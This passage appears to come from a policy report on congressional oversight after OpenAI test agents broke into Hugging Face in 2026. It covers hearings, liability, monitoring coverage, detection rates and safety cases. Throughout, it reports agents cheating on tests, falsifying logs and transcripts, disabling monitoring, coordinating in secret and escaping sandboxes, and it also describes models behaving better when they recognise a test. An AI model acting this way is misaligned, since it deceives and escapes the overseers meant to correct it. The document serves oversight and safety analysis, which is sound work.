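Hawley's central accusation, quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), was that OpenAI "knew that the AI agents were exhibiting rogue behavior" and let the tests go on. The outside inquiry he cited did not establish when OpenAI learned of the behaviour. OpenAI says that one team noticed it in May but that the managers who restarted testing in July did not know its extent. According to Casar's letter, the company's security systems also flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July. The company therefore had the information, but it is less clear that anyone who could stop the tests had put it together. The Next Web suggests asking who authorised the restart and where the May team's warning went. The internal communications that Hawley requested might show both.

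Hawley also complained that the outside investigators could not run the unreleased model behind 95% of the attack activity, and that OpenAI had redacted many details about it. Being unable to run the model seriously limited what they could find, because running it again under different conditions can show what it tends to do, beyond what the records show it did once.

Blumenthal, writing as an individual senator in the minority, asked about some of the same matters. He quoted an OpenAI employee who had told *Time* that related incidents had "been happening for a while" inside the company, and requested a list of all of them. Blumenthal (2026) also asked how OpenAI had failed to notice nearly 20,000 messages its agents had posted on public websites over several weeks. He further asked about the limits OpenAI had placed on the outside inquiry, and whether its board had rejected any advice from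 its safety committee.

Only Blumenthal's letter dealt in detail with a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released six days earlier. He wrote that OpenAI had acknowledged the model was "less monitorable", and he asked about two technical features, "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth". Designs of this kind generally let a model do more of its thinking as internal numbers before it writes anything down, which leaves people and monitoring software with less reasoning they can read and check. Blumenthal asked what OpenAI had done to assess this effect, and why it had released the model so soon after the company's agents had evaded safeguards. Most of the lawmakers' other questions covered only what had already gone wrong in July.

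Another Democrat, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they need to assess its models, according to *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (Associated Press, in Business Standard, 2026). A company might accept this more readily than publication, and the agencies have more technical staff than a Senate office.

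An OpenAI spokesman answered the senators' inquiries by saying the company had conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report. Neither OpenAI nor Hawley appears to have published a fuller reply, though the company may have sent Hawley documents privately. There is no sign that Congress then subpoenaed OpenAI, but Alabama did subpoena it over the breach, as the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced on 24 August. State attorneys general can take a company to court under their states' laws, so OpenAI may be at greater risk from them than from a senator's letter.

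Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, called Hawley's investigation a mild concession to public opposition and doubted that the company would comply. The Next Web considered it important because a Republican had joined an effort led by Democrats. No reply from the company is known, which supports Mother Jones's view. But Hawley held a hearing three weeks later, while the House had not held one in response to the request to Johnson.

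### What the letters left out

None of these letters went to Meta, which had confirmed a break-in by its own model five days before the House Democrats wrote. None went to Irregular either, although the models from Anthropic and Meta got out during its tests. The House members asked Anthropic why Irregular had missed the incidents, but Irregular's own records would be better evidence than a customer's explanation.

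The House letters and Blumenthal's also did not tell the companies to preserve their records, but 15 states told OpenAI to do so, according to The Next Web.

In many of their questions, lawmakers asked for the number of incidents but not the total number of runs. Ten escapes in 100 runs would suggest a far weaker sandbox than ten in 100,000. Anthropic had already published a total of 141,006 runs, and Casar then asked which models, dates and types of test that total covered. Lawmakers did not ask OpenAI a similar question about its own total.

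The members did not ask what share of harmful actions the companies' monitoring catches. They asked OpenAI whether and how it had monitored the agents, and Blumenthal asked what it had done to assess Astra's effect on oversight. A company could answer these questions truthfully without revealing that its monitoring missed half of the harmful actions. Press accounts of Hawley's questions do not mention a detection rate, though his request for documents may have been broad enough to include one.

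### The Senate hearing of 30 September

Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing, "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", the day before OpenAI's answers were due. Liu reports that, according to Hawley, Sam Altman declined an invitation to testify. Senators heard about OpenAI's conduct only from people outside the company. An OpenAI executive did appear at an Australian parliamentary hearing on 6 October, so the company was willing to answer some legislators in person, though Hawley had asked for more by inviting the chief executive.

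Chris Painter, the president of METR, said that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the evaluation, a total that the letters had not requested. By that count, about 12% joined the message board and 7% took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had worked out ways to cheat and then spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs. Painter called the attack "just an offshoot" of this larger effort. His account makes the logs more important, but also less trustworthy unless investigators can check them against records that the agents could not change.

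Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, said some models already knowingly deceive people while pursuing other goals. Senator Ruben Gallego asked him how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a form that people could not clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," he replied. He said researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason in language that was only partly English and not fully understandable. Developers could train another model to translate, but Hobbhahn called this brittle and said researchers had no reliable solution. He recommended independent evaluations throughout development and wanted developers to keep models' reasoning readable.

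Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, warned that companies could put AI in charge of building the AI that builds later models. Senators then argued over whether stricter American rules would benefit China.

The main legal proposal at the hearing was liability. Hawley said, "if you break it, you pay for it." In his earlier letter he had asked, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?", according to CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*.

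Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that under current law victims might be able to sue for negligence or product liability, and governments might be able to act against unfair or deceptive practices. Criminal law is harder to apply because it usually requires human intent. The federal hacking statute punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without authorisation, but nobody at OpenAI told the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, and an agent cannot be a defendant.

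To win a negligence case, a victim has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. American judges sometimes use a standard from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), which treats a company as negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose better monitoring costs $1 million, and without it a test has a 2% chance of causing $20 million of damage. The expected damage is only $400,000, so under this standard the company is not negligent and the victim bears the loss. If Hawley meant his phrase literally, it describes strict liability, under which the company pays the $20 million even if it took every reasonable precaution.

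Ohm suggested strict liability for the most serious cases, in which an agent injures or kills someone or damages critical infrastructure. That is narrower than Hawley's principle and might not cover the attack on Hugging Face, which hurt nobody. A narrow rule would be easier to pass, but a broader one would also give developers a reason to prevent smaller break-ins before an agent caused a serious one.

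Liability also works only if the company can pay. A developer worth $500 billion could lose no more than that in a disaster costing $2 trillion, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it too little reason to guard against the largest harms. To sue, victims would also have to know that an agent had harmed them. Two of the organisations that Claude models entered noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and the subcommittee's ranking member, said that companies might never report many incidents.

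On the day of Hawley's letter, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules, including a duty to give written notice when a model gets around security controls, according to The Next Web. These notices would create a steady record of incidents, so Congress would no longer have to send a new letter after each press report. But a company would still have to notice what its agents had done before it could report it, and that took OpenAI about a week in July.

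The day before the hearing, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California under the state's existing computer-access law. The group wants an order barring the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and does not seek damages. OpenAI called the case "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the breach was serious.

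### Covert tests by Congress's auditors

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts audits for Congress, tested four public chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) without telling the companies, and published its 61-page report in November 2026. Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, had asked it to investigate how people could misuse commercially available AI. In the GAO's tests, a model helped a person who wanted something harmful. The letters addressed a separate danger, because OpenAI's agents had caused harm that nobody requested.

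The investigators asked two of the chatbots to help plan a bombing and the other two to help plan an attack on the electrical grid. All four produced plans with specific targets, times and methods in less than 12 hours, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026). At least one refused some requests at first, but the investigators got around its safeguards. To check the plans, they consulted experts and visited sites, and found some mistakes, such as roads in the wrong place and high walls that would have hidden the targets.

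The GAO said the information was not new and that much of it was already on the internet. It was more concerned about speed, because it estimated that similar planning could have taken weeks or months without the chatbots. A comparison group using only a search engine would have made that estimate more convincing. The results also cannot show which company has the weakest safeguards, since the chatbots did not all receive the same task. Google said the spring tests had used earlier models. Anthropic said it could not verify the findings but did not dispute that a determined tester could get harmful material by lying about why they wanted it.

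The Government Accountability Office (GAO) could test the companies' safeguards itself, rather than rely on their descriptions, because anyone can use a public chatbot. It could not study the unreleased model from the Hugging Face attack in the same way, because its legal right to information mainly covers federal agencies and their contractors. To test for autonomous misbehaviour, the GAO would need a developer's cooperation or a new law.

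Hassan will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January 2027, and says one of her first hearings will be about AI risks and how to improve safety. Unless the rules change, she could subpoena an executive who declined to attend without needing anyone else's approval. Hawley will lose his subcommittee chair at the same time. If OpenAI has still not answered his 16 questions, his Democratic successor will decide whether to press for answers.

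## The records and tests that would show whether safeguards work

To find out whether a safeguard works, a committee needs records made at the time, along with totals and failure rates. It should also follow a single model from the first plan to train it, because some models never become products.

### Demands for each stage of a model's life

The evasive answers in the table are invented. Each could be true and still leave out what the committee needs to know.

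| Stage and safeguard | Record that would prove it | Question under oath | Evasive answer | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training: risk assessment | The dated assessment and the name of the person who approved it | Who assessed this model before training began, and what did they predict? | "We assess every model we release." | Did anyone assess this one, which you never planned to release? |
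| During training: stop criteria | Limits written before the run, and a log of every pause | What result would have stopped this run, and who could stop it without asking permission? | "Our teams are empowered to pause." | When did someone last do so, and who restarted the run? |
| During training: staff warnings | The warnings and the replies to them | How often has an employee advised stopping a run that then continued? | "We encourage people to speak up." | Who overruled them, and what reason did they write down? |
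| Internal use: monitoring | A list of all agent runs from the computing system, and the monitor's own list | What share of agent activity did you monitor? | "We monitor our internal agents." | How many runs are on the first list but not the second? |
| Internal use: shutdown | Timed results of every drill, including failed ones | How long did your last unannounced drill take? | "We can stop a model in seconds." | When does that clock start? |
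| Internal use: security of model weights | A list of all copies, and a log of who opened them | Where is every copy, and who can move one? | "We encrypt our weights." | When did testers last try to steal a copy, and how far did they get? |
| Outside testing | The contract, the testers' requests and their full report | What did the testers ask for that you refused? | "We gave them unprecedented access." | Could they run the model themselves and decide what to publish? |
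| Release: required test scores | Pass marks dated before the tests, and all results | Which safety tests did the released version fail? | "The model met our standards." | Did anyone change a standard after seeing the results? |
| After an incident: timeline | Original logs, alerts and messages, with times | When did an employee first see a sign of trouble, and what did they do? | "We acted as soon as we understood the problem." | How many alerts came before that? |

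The first question matters because a company's formal risk assessments may not cover every model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which follows Californian and European rules, applies to models the company has released, but only "in some cases" to those it uses internally. OpenAI may have assessed the model behind the July attack under another policy, and a dated document would show whether it did.

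OpenAI recently withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from release because of test results. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes the company's head of safety systems, who said that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users truthfully what it had done. A committee could ask what score would have been good enough for release, and whether anyone had written it down before the tests.

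### Who can stop a run, and how quickly

The leading companies' safety policies set conditions for halting development if safeguards are inadequate, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A senior body often makes that decision. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's internal councils review a response plan once a model reaches an alert threshold, while OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reports to the company's leadership and a board committee. Such bodies are suited to decisions that can wait a week, but some incidents develop within hours. In July, OpenAI's agents found a general way to cheat on their test within four hours, according to Greenblatt, and they first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face late on a Friday evening in California.

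The person on call therefore matters more than the council. On 27 June an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were using an improvised message board during a hacking test. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop, according to OpenAI's technical report. Eleven days later, agents built the board from which they organised the attack. The alert worked and staff investigated it, so better detection alone would not have helped. A committee should ask whether the staff applied a written rule and, if so, which one.

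OpenAI has since adopted a rule that staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The rule would presumably have stopped the June test, because the alert was real. A log of all serious alerts since August would show whether staff follow the rule.

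OpenAI said in November that its research systems now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). But giving the order can take much longer. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and similar secrets and took over a research cluster.

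OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. Staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so this could take just over an hour even if everyone followed the rules. A useful drill would begin with an unannounced fake violation and end when the last copy of the model had stopped. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down the family of models behind the attack, but six days later it found another version still running. Losing track of a copy also weakens security, because the company cannot protect that copy's weights.

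### Finding the runs that nobody monitored

In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI says it monitors all internal deployments that use tools. A month earlier, it had disclosed that agents sometimes launched software with monitoring switched off. The monitor's log cannot show whether this still happens, because it doesn't record unmonitored runs. The computing system, however, records every run because it has to assign chips to each one.

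Instead of checking every run, committee staff could pick 60 at random from the computing system's list and ask for the monitoring record of each. If only 95% of runs had records, the chance of finding all 60 would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. Finding all 60 would therefore be good evidence that more than 95% of runs had records, as long as the company could not influence which runs were picked.

The committee should also ask which models "all" includes. In August OpenAI's rule covered training and tests of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, so weaker models could fall outside it. Monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered, which gives a company a reason to define that activity narrowly.

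### What a clean test shows

If a developer tests an agent 1,000 times and sees no violations, it can say with 95% confidence that the true violation rate is no higher than about 0.3%. At that rate, each run would have a 99.7% chance of being clean, so the chance of 1,000 clean runs would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. At any higher rate, a clean result would be less likely. The true rate may be zero, but at 0.3% the developer should expect about 90 violations in 30,000 runs.

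A shortcut is to divide three by the number of clean runs.

| Test runs with no violations | Highest plausible rate | Violations to expect in 30,000 runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 900 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 90 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 9 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | About 1 |

The calculation assumes that the testers would have noticed any violation and that the runs were independent. If the 1,000 runs were 100 tasks repeated ten times each, and the agent behaved the same way every time it repeated a task, they would provide only as much evidence as 100 independent runs. Runs are also not independent if the agents communicate. In July, one agent started the main message board, and about 1,200 eventually used it.

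The most important assumption is that the tests resemble real use. Almost all the tasks that agents discussed on the board were ones no OpenAI model had ever solved, so a test with only solvable tasks might have shown no problems. Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that agents broke into forbidden systems less than one hundredth as often when they had the software and instructions its customers get. A company should therefore report results from its harshest tests and from tests under the conditions in which its own staff use the model.

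Real use also reveals problems that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some employees a model that could work on one problem for a long time. The model misbehaved in ways that earlier tests had not covered, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures before restoring it. A committee could ask for a list of all serious failures in the past year and whether a test or an accident revealed each one, since the tests are poor if accidents revealed most of them.

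Anthropic argued in a paper on 13 November that tests with a single question may not show how a model behaves as a conversation develops, according to Kumari in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

Even the total number of runs can be unclear. METR's president told senators that the July test involved about 10,000 agents, but the report by METR and Redwood Research mentions "tens of thousands" across several models. If the total was 30,000, the share of agents that joined the attack falls from 7% to about 2%. The two totals may cover different sets of runs, so a committee that asks for a total should also ask which runs it includes.

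### How many violations monitoring would miss

Suppose 100,000 runs contain 10 violations. The company monitors 95% of the runs, and its monitors catch 80% of the violations in them. It should expect to catch 10 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 7.6 violations and miss 2.4, of which 0.5 are in unmonitored runs and 1.9 get past the monitors.

This assumes that violations are as common in monitored runs as in unmonitored ones. They might not be, because an agent that switches off its monitor may also be more likely to do something else wrong. If half of the 10 violations were in the unmonitored 5% of runs, the company would catch only 4, although its coverage would still be 95%.

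In practice the company would know only how many violations it had caught, and would have to estimate the total from its detection rate. If it caught 8, a detection rate of 80% would imply about 10 in total, but a rate of 40% would imply about 20. Without a detection rate, a low number of caught violations could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitors miss many violations.

A company can estimate the share of violations its monitors catch by planting some and counting how many they find. If they find 40 of 50, the estimate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 67% to 89%. People who did not build the monitors should create the planted cases. According to Kumari, OpenAI described such tests in October, including some with agents that tried to evade or disable its monitoring. The committee should ask for the number of cases and the share that the monitors missed.

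When OpenAI replayed the July attack through its expanded monitoring system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. A real incident in September is better evidence than the replay, because the engineers could not have studied it beforehand. When a model in training reached the internet, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

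If the monitors wrongly flagged 1% of 95,000 harmless runs, staff would have to look through 950 false alarms to find about 8 real violations, and would probably start dismissing alerts too quickly. OpenAI reduces this problem by checking in layers. Probes look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity, then other models review its reasoning and actions, and AI investigators read the full transcript before a person gets involved. But each layer can also discard real violations. If each of three layers passed on 93% of the real violations it received, only about 80% would get through all three. A committee should therefore ask what share of all violations reach a person who can act on them.

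### When a model recognises a test

A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave better in tests than in actual use. Suppose it recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in them, but commits a violation in 1% of all other runs. In 1,000 tests, only the 100 it fails to recognise could reveal a violation, and there is a 37% chance that none of them does. The company would then report no violations and conclude that 30,000 runs in actual use would contain at most about 90. If the model mistook none of those runs for tests, the company should expect 300.

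There is some evidence that AI models behave better when they suspect they are being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that special training had cut secret rule-breaking by the model o3 from 13% of test runs to 0.4%. But the trained model also recognised tests more often, which may account for some of the improvement. The same month, Anthropic published a safety document, called a system card, with its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The system card reported that the model sometimes said it suspected a test. When researchers suppressed internal patterns linked to this suspicion, the model misbehaved more in some of the tests. Both models are old by December 2026 standards, and newer ones are probably better at recognising tests.

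The agents in the July attack wrongly believed that an automated grader would check their transcripts for cheating, and they tried to mislead it. OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. But agents that tailor their transcripts to mislead a grader could also behave differently when tested.

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines recommend tracking how often models recognise tests and setting limits that block further work, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express. A committee could ask what the limits are and how close the latest model came to them. It should also ask how the company measures recognition, because a model may recognise a test without showing it in its output. The best check is to compare test results with the model's behaviour in a sample of real work, where there is no test to recognise.

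### What written reasoning can leave out

Much monitoring depends on reading the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. This often works, as it did when the July agents wrote openly about cheating and investigators could quote them. But in 2025 Anthropic added hints to questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it in their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only about a quarter of the time, so a monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed the other cases.

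Training can make the problem worse. If a grader sees the reasoning and marks a model down for planning to cheat, the model may learn to leave out the plan and cheat anyway. OpenAI therefore has a guideline against showing the reasoning to automated graders. The company accidentally broke this rule while training some of its models. It found no clear sign that their reasoning had become less informative, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with the analysis. Congress could demand that developers list every training run in which a grader could see the model's reasoning, along with the date someone first noticed.

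Probes of a model's internal activity do not depend on what it writes, so they could catch some of what its written reasoning leaves out. But engineers usually build them from known examples of bad behaviour, so they might miss new kinds. A committee could ask for results from the same monitoring test on GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, since Astra's monitorability worried Senator Blumenthal. If the newer model hid more, the old detection rate would no longer apply.

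### Safety cases

Developers can present their records and test results in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development as well, including training. The developer has to state a claim, break it into smaller claims and give evidence for each, so that a critic can find any that are weak.

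For a training run, the main claim might be that the agents will not harm anyone outside the company. It could depend on three others: the agents cannot reach the internet, monitors will notice if they do, and staff will stop them in time. Before July 2026, OpenAI could have offered its network controls as evidence that the agents could not reach the internet, but that claim was false. If anyone had been responsible for updating the argument, the decision of 27 June would have cast serious doubt on the claim that staff would stop the agents in time.

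Such a case can also exaggerate how much protection several safeguards provide together. If three layers each fail once in ten attempts, all three fail together once in a thousand attempts when the failures are independent, but once in ten when the same flaw causes them all. In July a single piece of software gave OpenAI's agents both a place to exchange messages and a way onto the internet. A committee should therefore ask which safeguards share software, passwords or staff.

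OpenAI supports safety cases but has not said clearly how far it has got with them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, says structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" because AI is harder to predict than aircraft or nuclear plants. By 18 November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced. A committee can ask for its first completed safety case, the names of the people who approved it, and the objections they received.

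The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they would not apply to the October incidents, which happened during ordinary internal work. Congress could require a safety case for each stage, since a model that is safe in a sealed sandbox may not be safe with access to the company's code.

A safety case can fail. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was already safe. A developer that wants to start a training run is also tempted to assume the run is safe. Congress could reduce that temptation by having an outside expert try to refute the developer's safety case before the run begins.

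### Two reports on one attack

On 26 August, OpenAI published an account of the Hugging Face attack, and METR and Redwood published a joint one. The table compares the two accounts, using page counts from Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 37 pages | 91 pages |
| Period | April to July, plus later repairs | Mostly 7 to 13 July |
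| Main subject | How the break-ins happened and what OpenAI would change | What the agents did together and why |
| Access | OpenAI's own systems and staff | About 1,300 transcripts, a copy of the message board and talks with nine researchers |
| The model behind most of the attack | Shut down after the attack | No access |
| Quotations from the agents' reasoning | Almost none | Up to 30 in the original words, others paraphrased |
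| Control over publication | OpenAI | OpenAI could remove any non-public information |

Investigators who can study only what a company selects may not know what they are missing. Greenblatt, from Redwood, worked with Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR at OpenAI's offices for six days. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, it invited them back twice and eventually supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. From the larger set, they learned that "PHASEONE" was the name of an agent that was organising hundreds of others. They had previously thought it was a stage in one of the agents' projects.

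The investigators could not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well the company had investigated, or whether its planned repairs would be enough. Congress would most want these questions answered. METR had argued in July, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, that companies should log such incidents and have independent researchers trace the worst ones to their causes, but the inquiry that followed covered much less.

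OpenAI also removed some context about how the main model had been trained and used. The investigators said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they noted. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free computing. They also admitted that they had considered whether harsh findings would discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

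The investigation's most surprising limitation is that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, also helped analyse the evidence. Many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents running on that model. The agents made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and sometimes accepted an attacking agent's view of what it was doing. The investigators did not notice the agents lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed. A future inquiry should at least use a model from another company and have people check a random sample.

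The two reports disagree in places, which is useful to a committee. OpenAI wrote that its agents went to Hugging Face to find or steal solutions to their tasks. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. If METR and Redwood are right, hiding the answers would not have removed the motive.

The reports also differ on tampering. OpenAI said that none of the attempts it saw had affected the logs its graders and monitors read. METR and Redwood evaluated transcripts and found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them. Both statements could be true if OpenAI keeps separate logs that the agents could not alter, and a committee should ask to see those logs. The copy of the message board dates from 20 July, a day after agents gained control of the system that stored the board. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered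 the messages but could not rule it out. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend storing records where nobody can edit them afterwards, which would prevent this doubt.

*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* complains that OpenAI's report includes almost none of the models' reasoning and none of its employees' reasoning. The lack of employees' reasoning matters because it leaves the decision of 27 June unexplained. Senator Richard Blumenthal accused OpenAI of dictating the terms of the audit in his office's *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (2026). His accusation is partly fair, since OpenAI set the dates and controlled publication, but the company also gave the investigators more data than it had first planned.

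A reader quoted in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* suggested that, after a serious enough incident, the law should require the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has. The board investigates air crashes, can subpoena records, and decides for itself what to publish, though manufacturers still help with the technical work. An AI equivalent could have set its own dates, questioned the on-call staff, and tested the main model in a secure setting.

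### What belongs in closed session

A committee can ask most of these questions in public, because the answers would not help anyone attack a company. These answers include the number of agent runs, the share the company monitors, its detection rate, the length of a shutdown drill, and the date on which a manager overruled a warning. Publishing them would also let voters and customers compare companies. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. That body could start by setting common definitions of a "run" and a "violation".

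Raw transcripts should stay private at first, and so should details of unrepaired security flaws, the locations of a company's model weights, and the exact signs that set off its monitors. Published details of a monitor could also end up in the training data of later models, which might learn to evade the monitor. If an organisation does not yet know about a break-in, the developer should tell it before the break-in is discussed at a hearing.

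Some answers need both a public and a closed session. An executive could state in public that monitors caught 40 of 50 planted violations, then show the committee the ten misses in the closed session. Staff with technical training could check that the 50 cases were realistic and that the company had not left out a worse set of results. The committee could then publish its own judgement of the figure without revealing how the ten violations got past the monitors.
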